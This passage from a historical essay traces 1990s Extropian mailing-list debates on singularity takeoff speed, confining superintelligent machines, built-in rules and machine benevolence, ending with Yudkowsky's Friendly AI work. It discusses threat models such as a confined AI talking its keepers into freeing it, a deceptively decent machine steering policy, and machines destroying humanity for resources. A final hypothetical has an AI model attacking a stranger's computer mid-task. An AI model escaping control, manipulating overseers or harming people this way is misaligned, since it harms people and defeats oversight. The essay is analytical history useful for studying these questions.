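| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 … | 8 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | No limit |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 … | No limit |

When *r* is below 2, the total is 4/(2 − *r*) years. So the loop can run away even if the work keeps getting harder, as long as difficulty grows more slowly than speed. When *r* is exactly 2, the two cancel out and computers keep doubling in speed every two years, as they did before. When *r* is above 2, progress slows.

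Even if each doubling takes less time than the last, progress may accelerate forever without reaching infinity on any date. If the doublings took 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 … years, for example, the total would pass ten years at the 83rd doubling and would eventually pass any other number too. Real computers would not reach infinity under any of these assumptions. If the total is finite, the doublings come closer and closer together until they reach some limit that the calculation leaves out.

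Hanson was therefore right that the outcome depends on how fast the task gets harder, and this holds for Yudkowsky's example too. But Hanson had no estimate of *r* either, so a runaway remained possible.

### Evidence from ordinary computers

Two weeks later, Finney commented on Yudkowsky's outline for a pamphlet called "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". The outline presented the loop as something still to come, but Finney pointed out that engineers already used fast computers to design faster ones. This feedback had been running for years and had produced steady exponential growth.

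If better tools kept arriving while the doubling time stayed about the same, the work was probably getting harder at a similar rate. That favours Hanson, but not decisively, because computers were doing only part of the work. If they do a tenth of the thinking behind a new chip, making them infinitely fast saves only a tenth of the thinking time. The effect could be much larger once they do all of it, but the history of human engineers with good tools can't show by how much.

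Finney also pointed out that if everyone thinks and lives ten times as fast, ten times as much happens in a calendar year, but progress feels no quicker to them. Only someone who had stayed at the old speed would see a singularity. He thought the 2025 date might work for dramatic effect, but that nobody could predict the timing. He wrote that AI had made almost no progress since the 1950s.

Hanson also questioned whether a machine could improve its own mind. List member Dan Clemmensen had argued that people and companies are bad at upgrading themselves, whereas a superintelligence made partly of computers could understand and reprogram itself. Clemmensen expected it to become so fast that it would turn its own mass into a neutron star to get even faster. In *Re: Darwinian Extropy*, Hanson (1996) asked why such a mind would understand itself any better than humans understand themselves, and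 added that even full understanding might not lead to much improvement.

A machine has one clear advantage over a brain because it can copy itself, change the copy and test the result. But it can read a program without knowing why the program works. A neural network of the kind Minsky had complained about at EXTRO 2 might have to improve itself by trial and error, which would work but probably take longer.

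### From the 1997 panel to the 1998 debate

The Extropy Institute held a panel on the dispute, "AI Onset: Continuity or Singularity?", at EXTRO 3 in San Jose in August 1997. The Institute lists Minsky, Hanson, Merkle, Carl Feynman and Peter Voss as the speakers.

In September 1998 Hanson tried to focus the list on Vinge's version of the argument. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) includes contributions from Hanson, Yudkowsky, Finney and Vinge himself. By then Yudkowsky had published a longer version of the doubling example, in which computers reached human equivalence around 2035, the same year as in Moravec's figures. Before attacking it, Hanson called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth.

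Hanson argued that if doubling times depended on humanity's total brainpower, they should have shortened as the population grew, and they had not. If they depended on the number of hardware researchers, they should have shortened as that field expanded. He also did not think that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the time to the next doubling.

Yudkowsky conceded that recursive Moore's law "does not describe a plausible situation", because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. He had meant it to illustrate positive feedback. He still thought it too pessimistic, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence rather than speed. He believed he could create a mind with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, given as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He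 thought the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

This claim was more ambitious than the one he had given up, and he had less to support it. He said he was no authority on nanotechnology and relied on Drexler for the claim that extremely fast hardware was possible. The part about intelligence rested on his confidence that he could write the program.

Hanson argued against a change that takes days, but he allowed for rapid growth. When Finney suggested that computers might come to supply nearly all the world's thinking, Hanson answered that even then, at existing rates of improvement, the economy might double every two years. He was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Such growth, about 41 percent a year, would still have transformed the world within a working lifetime.

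### A surge instead of a singularity

*Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998) collects short essays by Hanson, More, Yudkowsky and others. Hanson now gave reasons for expecting intelligence to become harder to improve. People usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, so extra years of study eventually add less and less. Average IQ scores had risen a lot during the century, but at a steady rate. Computers had in effect made engineers much smarter for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design problems had also become harder.

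He also distinguished a jump in output from faster growth. If a quicker mind makes calculations cheaper, the economy gains once but may not grow faster afterwards. This is a good objection to anyone who expects a single fast machine to change everything. It is less effective against a loop, which would produce one such gain after another at a speed that again depends on how hard each new gain is to find.

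More was a sceptic too. He had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he did not see why it should quickly become much smarter than that. Humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists had not managed to raise it. Faster thinking alone would not solve this, a point Vinge had made in 1993 when he asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. Alexander Chislenko, another contributor, argued that if people could already model a small insect, a millionfold increase in memory and speed would give them a lot of very fast insects.

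More also argued that a superintelligence would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and companies. If building and testing each new computer took six months no matter how fast its designers thought, the steps in Yudkowsky's series would stop shrinking at six months, and their total would have no limit. But computing power would still grow a thousandfold every five years, so such delays could rule out infinity and still leave people very little time to adjust. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which major improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. He was still writing about the subject in 2025, when he published "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in *Extropic Thoughts*.

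In the *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, Vinge reduced his claim to saying that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than past advances. He said the change might be sudden (a "hard takeoff") or gradual (a "soft takeoff"). Hanson gave up, complaining that Vinge had dramatic opinions about speed but would not elaborate on them or defend them.

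Vinge called it foolish to bet on the outcome, but said he thought a very hard takeoff was most likely, starting from many small computing processes spread across a network. He thought the next most likely outcome was no singularity, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of their own software. He ranked gentler routes, such as people gradually merging with their computers, below both.

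## Would superintelligent machines be benign?

If a superintelligence would treat humans well in any case, how suddenly it arrives matters much less. By 1995, Extropians could read reasons to doubt that it would, because Vinge's 1993 essay also discussed whether people could control such a machine.

### Confinement and built-in rules

Eric Drexler had argued that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them physically or building rules into them. Vinge thought neither method would work.

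He argued against confinement by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years, the prisoner would surely think of some "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. At that ratio, a year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for the masters.

The escape Vinge described only works if the masters act on the machine's advice. They could ignore it, but then they would have no reason to keep the machine. Vinge also assumed that the machine would want to leave, and thinking fast doesn't by itself make a mind want that. He made a good case that confinement is poor protection against a hostile machine, but he did not show that a machine would be hostile.

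He argued that safety rules would not survive competition. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than one without them, so people competing with each other would build the dangerous version. He expected laws against such machines to fail too, because a ban would just let somebody else get them first. The strength of this argument depends on how much the rules reduce a machine's capability. Customers often pay extra for safety, so a rule with a small effect might survive in a market, though probably not in an arms race.

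Vinge thought a mind built from nothing might be more benign than an enhanced human, because evolution has taught humans to treat competition as deadly. He also found some hope in I. J. Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", the rule that you should treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. Most of Vinge's friends did not believe in it, because it is hard to say what anyone gains by following it. A machine would have a reason to be kind only if it suspected that something stronger might be watching.

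### Values by design or by upbringing

The question appears in surviving list posts from August 1996. List member David Musick had written that advanced artificial life would probably overwhelm present forms of life, and that this was a good thing. Voss (1996) answered in *Controlling AI*, "I'll die trying!" He wanted major advances in ethics and psychology before machines outsmarted everyone, so that people would know which purposes to give them.

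Max More thought superintelligence would probably arrive before good robots, so it would still need people for physical work. But a mind running on the computer networks could extort a great deal from them, so he wanted researchers to pay attention to the values they built in. Anders Sandberg, writing from Sweden, agreed but thought values might be hard to code. He liked the novelist David Brin's idea that people could bring up AIs a bit like human children.

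Upbringing works on children because they are born with the capacities it depends on. In Minsky's account of Freud, a child absorbs the values of a person it is attached to. A machine without anything like attachment could learn exactly what its teachers value without caring about it, so Sandberg's plan still leaves a difficult design problem.

### A machine that seems decent

On 3 September Nicholas Bostrom asked whether a machine a million times faster than a brain could steer society while seeming perfectly decent. He is the philosopher who later, as Nick Bostrom, wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). The post is signed with his name, and the replies quote an address at the London School of Economics.

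Robin Hanson had said that the police would hunt down a machine that misbehaved. Bostrom accepted this for a machine only somewhat smarter than a brilliant human, since a laboratory could switch it off. But he argued that a much faster machine could make suggestions that each seemed reasonable and gradually shifted attitudes and policy. Its power would depend on how much sociology and psychology remained to be discovered, because it could use patterns that everyone else took for coincidences. It would also depend on how close society already was to a disaster, such as an escalating quarrel between China and the United States. He thought a single malicious machine of this kind would more likely than not be able to annihilate humanity within decades.

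Hanson agreed that if one mean machine got far ahead of everything else, the world would be at its mercy. But he expected no machine to get very far ahead, so the machines could police each other.

Bostrom had two answers. A machine might improve itself so fast that the contest was over before anyone knew it had begun, which takes the argument back to the dispute about speed. His other answer works even if progress is slow. Later machines would be built on the first one's discoveries and might inherit its values, so the police could end up agreeing with the criminal. He listed three ways the first machine might turn out bad:

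- Its makers program it wrongly.
- A bad group builds it, for military or commercial purposes. The group would probably be powerful already, and its values would spread to later machines.
- Intelligent minds converge on the same values because those values are objectively true, and the truth is that humans should go.

Bostrom wondered in brackets whether people should perhaps let it happen in the third case. Hanson's policing is a reasonable defence against isolated accidents, but it needs police who care about humans, which having many machines doesn't guarantee.

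### Forste's argument from many values

In *Thinking about the future*, Eric Watt Forste (1996), who had sat on the EXTRO 2 panel about the list, was sure that a superintelligence could do what Bostrom described but doubted that it would want to. He expected a very capable mind to find a single project boring and to pursue many at once. He thought destroying civilisation would interfere with most of them, especially those that benefit from human cooperation. Its other values would restrain a destructive one, much as people's interest in money, sex and consensual power usually restrains any taste for violence. He said he might be refusing to see the danger and asked for solid counterarguments.

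Dan Clemmensen supplied one the next day. A superintelligence might decide that as much computing capacity as possible would best serve its goals. It could then turn all available resources into computers and wipe out humanity "as a trivial side effect". Clemmensen said he could think of many goals that would lead to this outcome. He had given the general reason in an earlier post, where he wrote that a more intelligent machine can achieve almost any goal more easily.

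This is a strong reply, because having many values doesn't help against it. Forste's damping works on a goal that conflicts with the machine's other goals, but more computing power helps with all of them, so every project gives the machine a reason to acquire it. For Forste's argument to hold, at least one project would have to require living humans and matter enough to outweigh the rest.

Forste thought he had such a reason, and he drew on the economist Friedrich Hayek to make the case. Hayek had argued that much useful knowledge is local, scattered among individuals, and available to others only through market prices. A machine would need sensors and limbs to act in the world, Forste argued, but instead of building them, it could trade with five billion humans who already had sensors, limbs, and local knowledge.

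Clemmensen thought this would hold for only a few weeks. The machine would take control of a lot of money, order machine tools, hire people to build the first nanotechnology assemblers, and then no longer need the people. Working through contracts and management would be slower than using the assemblers. The timetable is implausible, but the argument also works if the change takes fifty years. Trade protects people only while they are worth more to the machine than the matter and energy they use. Much of the local knowledge Hayek had in mind is about what other humans want and can do, so it would lose its value if those humans were gone.

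Another member, Nadia Reed Raven St Crow, asked why a machine that could back itself up endlessly would be malicious. St Crow could easily imagine harm as a side effect, though, and compared it to people paving over a forest to build a city. Clemmensen admitted he had no practical argument for why a superintelligence should preserve humanity, but hoped it would find a compelling reason to be nice.

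### As soon as possible, or as surely as possible

In *Sites*, a post of 18 November, Yudkowsky (1996) described the "Interim Meaning of Life" as getting to the singularity as fast as possible. Tim Freeman, who read the list only occasionally, objected by private email, and Yudkowsky shared the exchange with Freeman's permission in *Interim purpose* (1996).

Freeman's alternative was to maximize the chance of reaching the singularity. He thought that any suffering in the meantime was insignificant compared with what people would lose if it never happened. In his view, nobody had any idea how to build a stable society of enhanced humans, or even one stable enhanced human, so it was prudent to be able to wait. He recommended eating less to live longer, with cryonics as the second choice.

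Yudkowsky answered that the fastest path was also the most probable. He wrote that if the singularity had not happened by 2035, it never would, and asked Freeman how long he thought things were going to last. He was not worried about stability, because he thought even an unstable enhanced human could probably get there in three months.

The two goals coincide only if waiting brings danger and no benefit. Suppose, as an illustration neither man gave, that each year carries a 1 percent risk of a catastrophe that rules out the singularity. A ten-year delay would then reduce the chance of reaching it by almost 10 percent. The delay would still be worthwhile if the extra preparation raised the chance of a good result from 80 percent to 89 percent. If the result is certain to be good, preparation can't improve it, so it is better to hurry.

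Freeman worried that people revived from cryonics might be little more than pets. Yudkowsky replied that the Powers would be ethical, and that he was surer of this than that the sun would rise tomorrow. He thought they would kill humans without keeping copies only if human survival threatened them and human life had no meaning. Freeman said he feared evil less than being irrelevant, which he thought was no better than being dead. Yudkowsky expected the Powers to upgrade him.

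### "The Powers will be ethical"

On 2 December Yudkowsky named the ethics of the Powers as a problem for after the singularity. All anyone needed to know for now was the answer, "of course". When list members compared this to worship, he set out his reasoning the following day. It has roughly these steps:

1. A mind justifies most of its goals by larger ones. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch.
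2. A sufficiently smart mind questions every goal, and finds that the ones it got from evolution or its makers have no justification of their own.
3. There is a goal that justifies itself, the "Meaning of Life", and it is the same for every observer.
4. The mind can discover this goal, and the discovery can override the goals it started with.
5. Human life matters according to this goal.

The first step is plausible, but the second needs a motive, because a mind can judge only by the goals it already has. A machine that wants to protect its owner may examine that goal and conclude that dropping it would leave the owner unprotected.

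Yudkowsky supported the third step with an analogy to the First Cause, which one would expect not to depend on anything else. But the chain of reasons might end in goals that nothing justifies. Damien Sullivan, who posted as Twirlip of Greymist, had already asked whose valuation of a life should count. To Sullivan, the meaning of a chicken's life was to feed him. He later pointed out that Yudkowsky did not know what the Meaning was, yet assumed that any Power that found it would be ethical.

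Yudkowsky partly conceded the fourth step. In a passage Hara Ra quoted on 28 December, he wrote that he could not disprove the existence of Powers unbound by ethics, and that the answer depended on how far a Power could redesign itself. Hara Ra's only comment was that the thread became theology if one replaced "Powers" with "God". Even if a mind is completely free to redesign itself, that freedom doesn't give it a reason to do so. It could recognise a moral truth and not want to act on it.

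Yudkowsky did not argue on the list for the last step, which is the one that protects people. He said his reasons were unpublished. He added that if human lives had no objective meaning, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms. Sullivan replied, "I care." Bostrom's third case had raised the same possibility in September.

Yudkowsky also argued, as a fallback, that a Power that could not yet work out the Meaning would adopt the search for it as an interim goal. This is open to Clemmensen's objection, since a mind searching for the meaning of life would want as many computers as any other mind.

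### Laws and wires

Late in December the argument turned to whether people should build moral rules into machines regardless. Lee Daniel Crocker, a programmer, wrote that intelligence was not sufficient for morality and perhaps not even necessary. The novelist Ayn Rand had held that people could use reason to derive ethics from objective reality. If so, a very smart robot might reason its way to benevolence. Crocker was not convinced, so he wanted moral codes that only the human creators could override. Eugene Leitl objected that the real world was too fuzzy for simple rules to contain.

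Yudkowsky thought such rules would be dangerous. An unerasable rule to protect humans would interfere with the rest of the machine's ethics and leave it with the emotional maturity of a flatworm. The machine would eventually try to get around the rule, would probably succeed, and might then squash humanity. If the rule held, the machine might become a well-meaning dictator that nobody could challenge, as in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", where robots protect humans so thoroughly that the humans can hardly do anything.

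The objection about dictatorship is stronger than the one about revolt, because a single badly written rule that overrides everything else could do a lot of damage even if the machine never revolted. The objection about revolt assumes that the machine has other, truer wishes that the rule holds back. A machine that has wanted to protect humans from the start would not necessarily feel restrained by the rule.

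Crocker asked why he should accept Yudkowsky's wild speculations over his own, and said he would keep the hard-wiring. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had hard-wired people too, yet people still choose celibacy. In *Goal-based AI*, Crocker (1996) replied that evolution was stupid and engineers could do better. He would let a machine reach any conclusion, but physically prevent it from acting until it had persuaded him to trust it. Yudkowsky warned that this would release dishonest minds and keep honest ones locked up. Crocker's plan also faces the same problem as Vinge's prisoner, because a machine that is allowed to talk to its keeper can already affect the world.

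Yudkowsky's plan was to give machines "ethics instead of emotion" and let them loose. Forste complained that nobody had adequately explained the difference, but he still was not very worried about malevolent machines.

### Benevolence becomes a design problem

Yudkowsky's certainty faded over the next few years. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, from September 1998, he recalled having been sure that the Powers would be ethical, and called his old vision "suspiciously malleable to my own desires". In January 1999 he wrote that he had no clue what the objective morality was and wanted superintelligences to find out. A month later he still expected them to pay little attention to the goals they started with, which would mean that programmers could do little to make them benign.

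By 15 June 2001 Yudkowsky had reversed this view. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he treated benevolence as something programmers have to design. He defined Friendly AI as producing actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in systems that can make real-world plans, including systems far beyond the human level. He ruled out methods that rely on the machine being stupid or believing something false, because they would fail as the machine improved.

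Yudkowsky separated three tasks. Content means getting a particular decision right, acquisition means building a machine that can learn what is right, and structure means building one that wants to learn it. He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI, since a capable machine would be good at learning anyway. With the right structure, a machine could also correct its programmers' moral mistakes. Structure supplies what was missing from Sandberg's idea of bringing machines up like children, and from Yudkowsky's own 1996 argument, which assumed that the wish to be ethical would come with intelligence.

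He also changed which assumptions counted as cautious. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue should assume half the expected traffic, but the engineer designing it should assume ten times as much, most of it heavy trucks. Likewise, an AI designer should assume that the machine improves within weeks or hours, can hide its thoughts, and can survive without cooperating with humans, and that its programmers make fundamental philosophical errors. One unfriendly machine among millions may do severe damage, so designers could no longer rely on Hanson's policing.

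Clemmensen's side effect reappears in the story of a machine that converts the solar system into computers to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Yudkowsky replied that the story is alarming only because everyone who hears it recognises the machine's behaviour as unfriendly, and that a machine might be built to share the understanding behind that judgement. This answers the worry that nobody could write a complete list of rules. Whether the machine would act on that understanding depends on its structure, and the programmers would have to avoid making even one mistake in that structure that they could not undo.

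The Extropy Institute opened EXTRO 5 in San Jose on the day *Creating Friendly AI* came out. The programme in the institute's records includes a panel, "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence", with Yudkowsky, Sandberg, Michael Korns and John Smart. Only the panel's title and the names are known, but no title at EXTRO 2 had mentioned the subject.

### Knowing that an act is harmful

To help test the claim that intelligence brings ethics, suppose an AI model attacks a stranger's computer system while carrying out a task, and does so just as often when researchers tell it that the stranger is a real person. Suppose also that when they ask the model separately, it says such an attack would be harmful.

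This would be a counterexample to the simple claim that a mind smart enough to recognise harm will avoid it, and it would support Crocker against Yudkowsky's 1996 position. It wouldn't refute Yudkowsky's full argument, which concerned minds that can question and rewrite all their goals. It also wouldn't be evidence for or against the existence of objective moral truths.

The gap between the model's answers and its conduct could have several explanations. The model might recognise the harm during the attack and carry on. It might never consider the harm while busy with the task, like Minsky's schoolboy, who knew a fact in one form but could not use it in another. Or it might not believe what the researchers told it about the target.

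If a smarter model then attacked less often, that would not be enough to show that intelligence brings ethics. The model might behave well because it detects signs of a test, and it may behave differently elsewhere. Its better record could also come from training, since developers train models in conduct as well as ability. To separate the effects of intelligence and training, researchers would have to compare models that differ in intelligence but have had the same training in how to behave.
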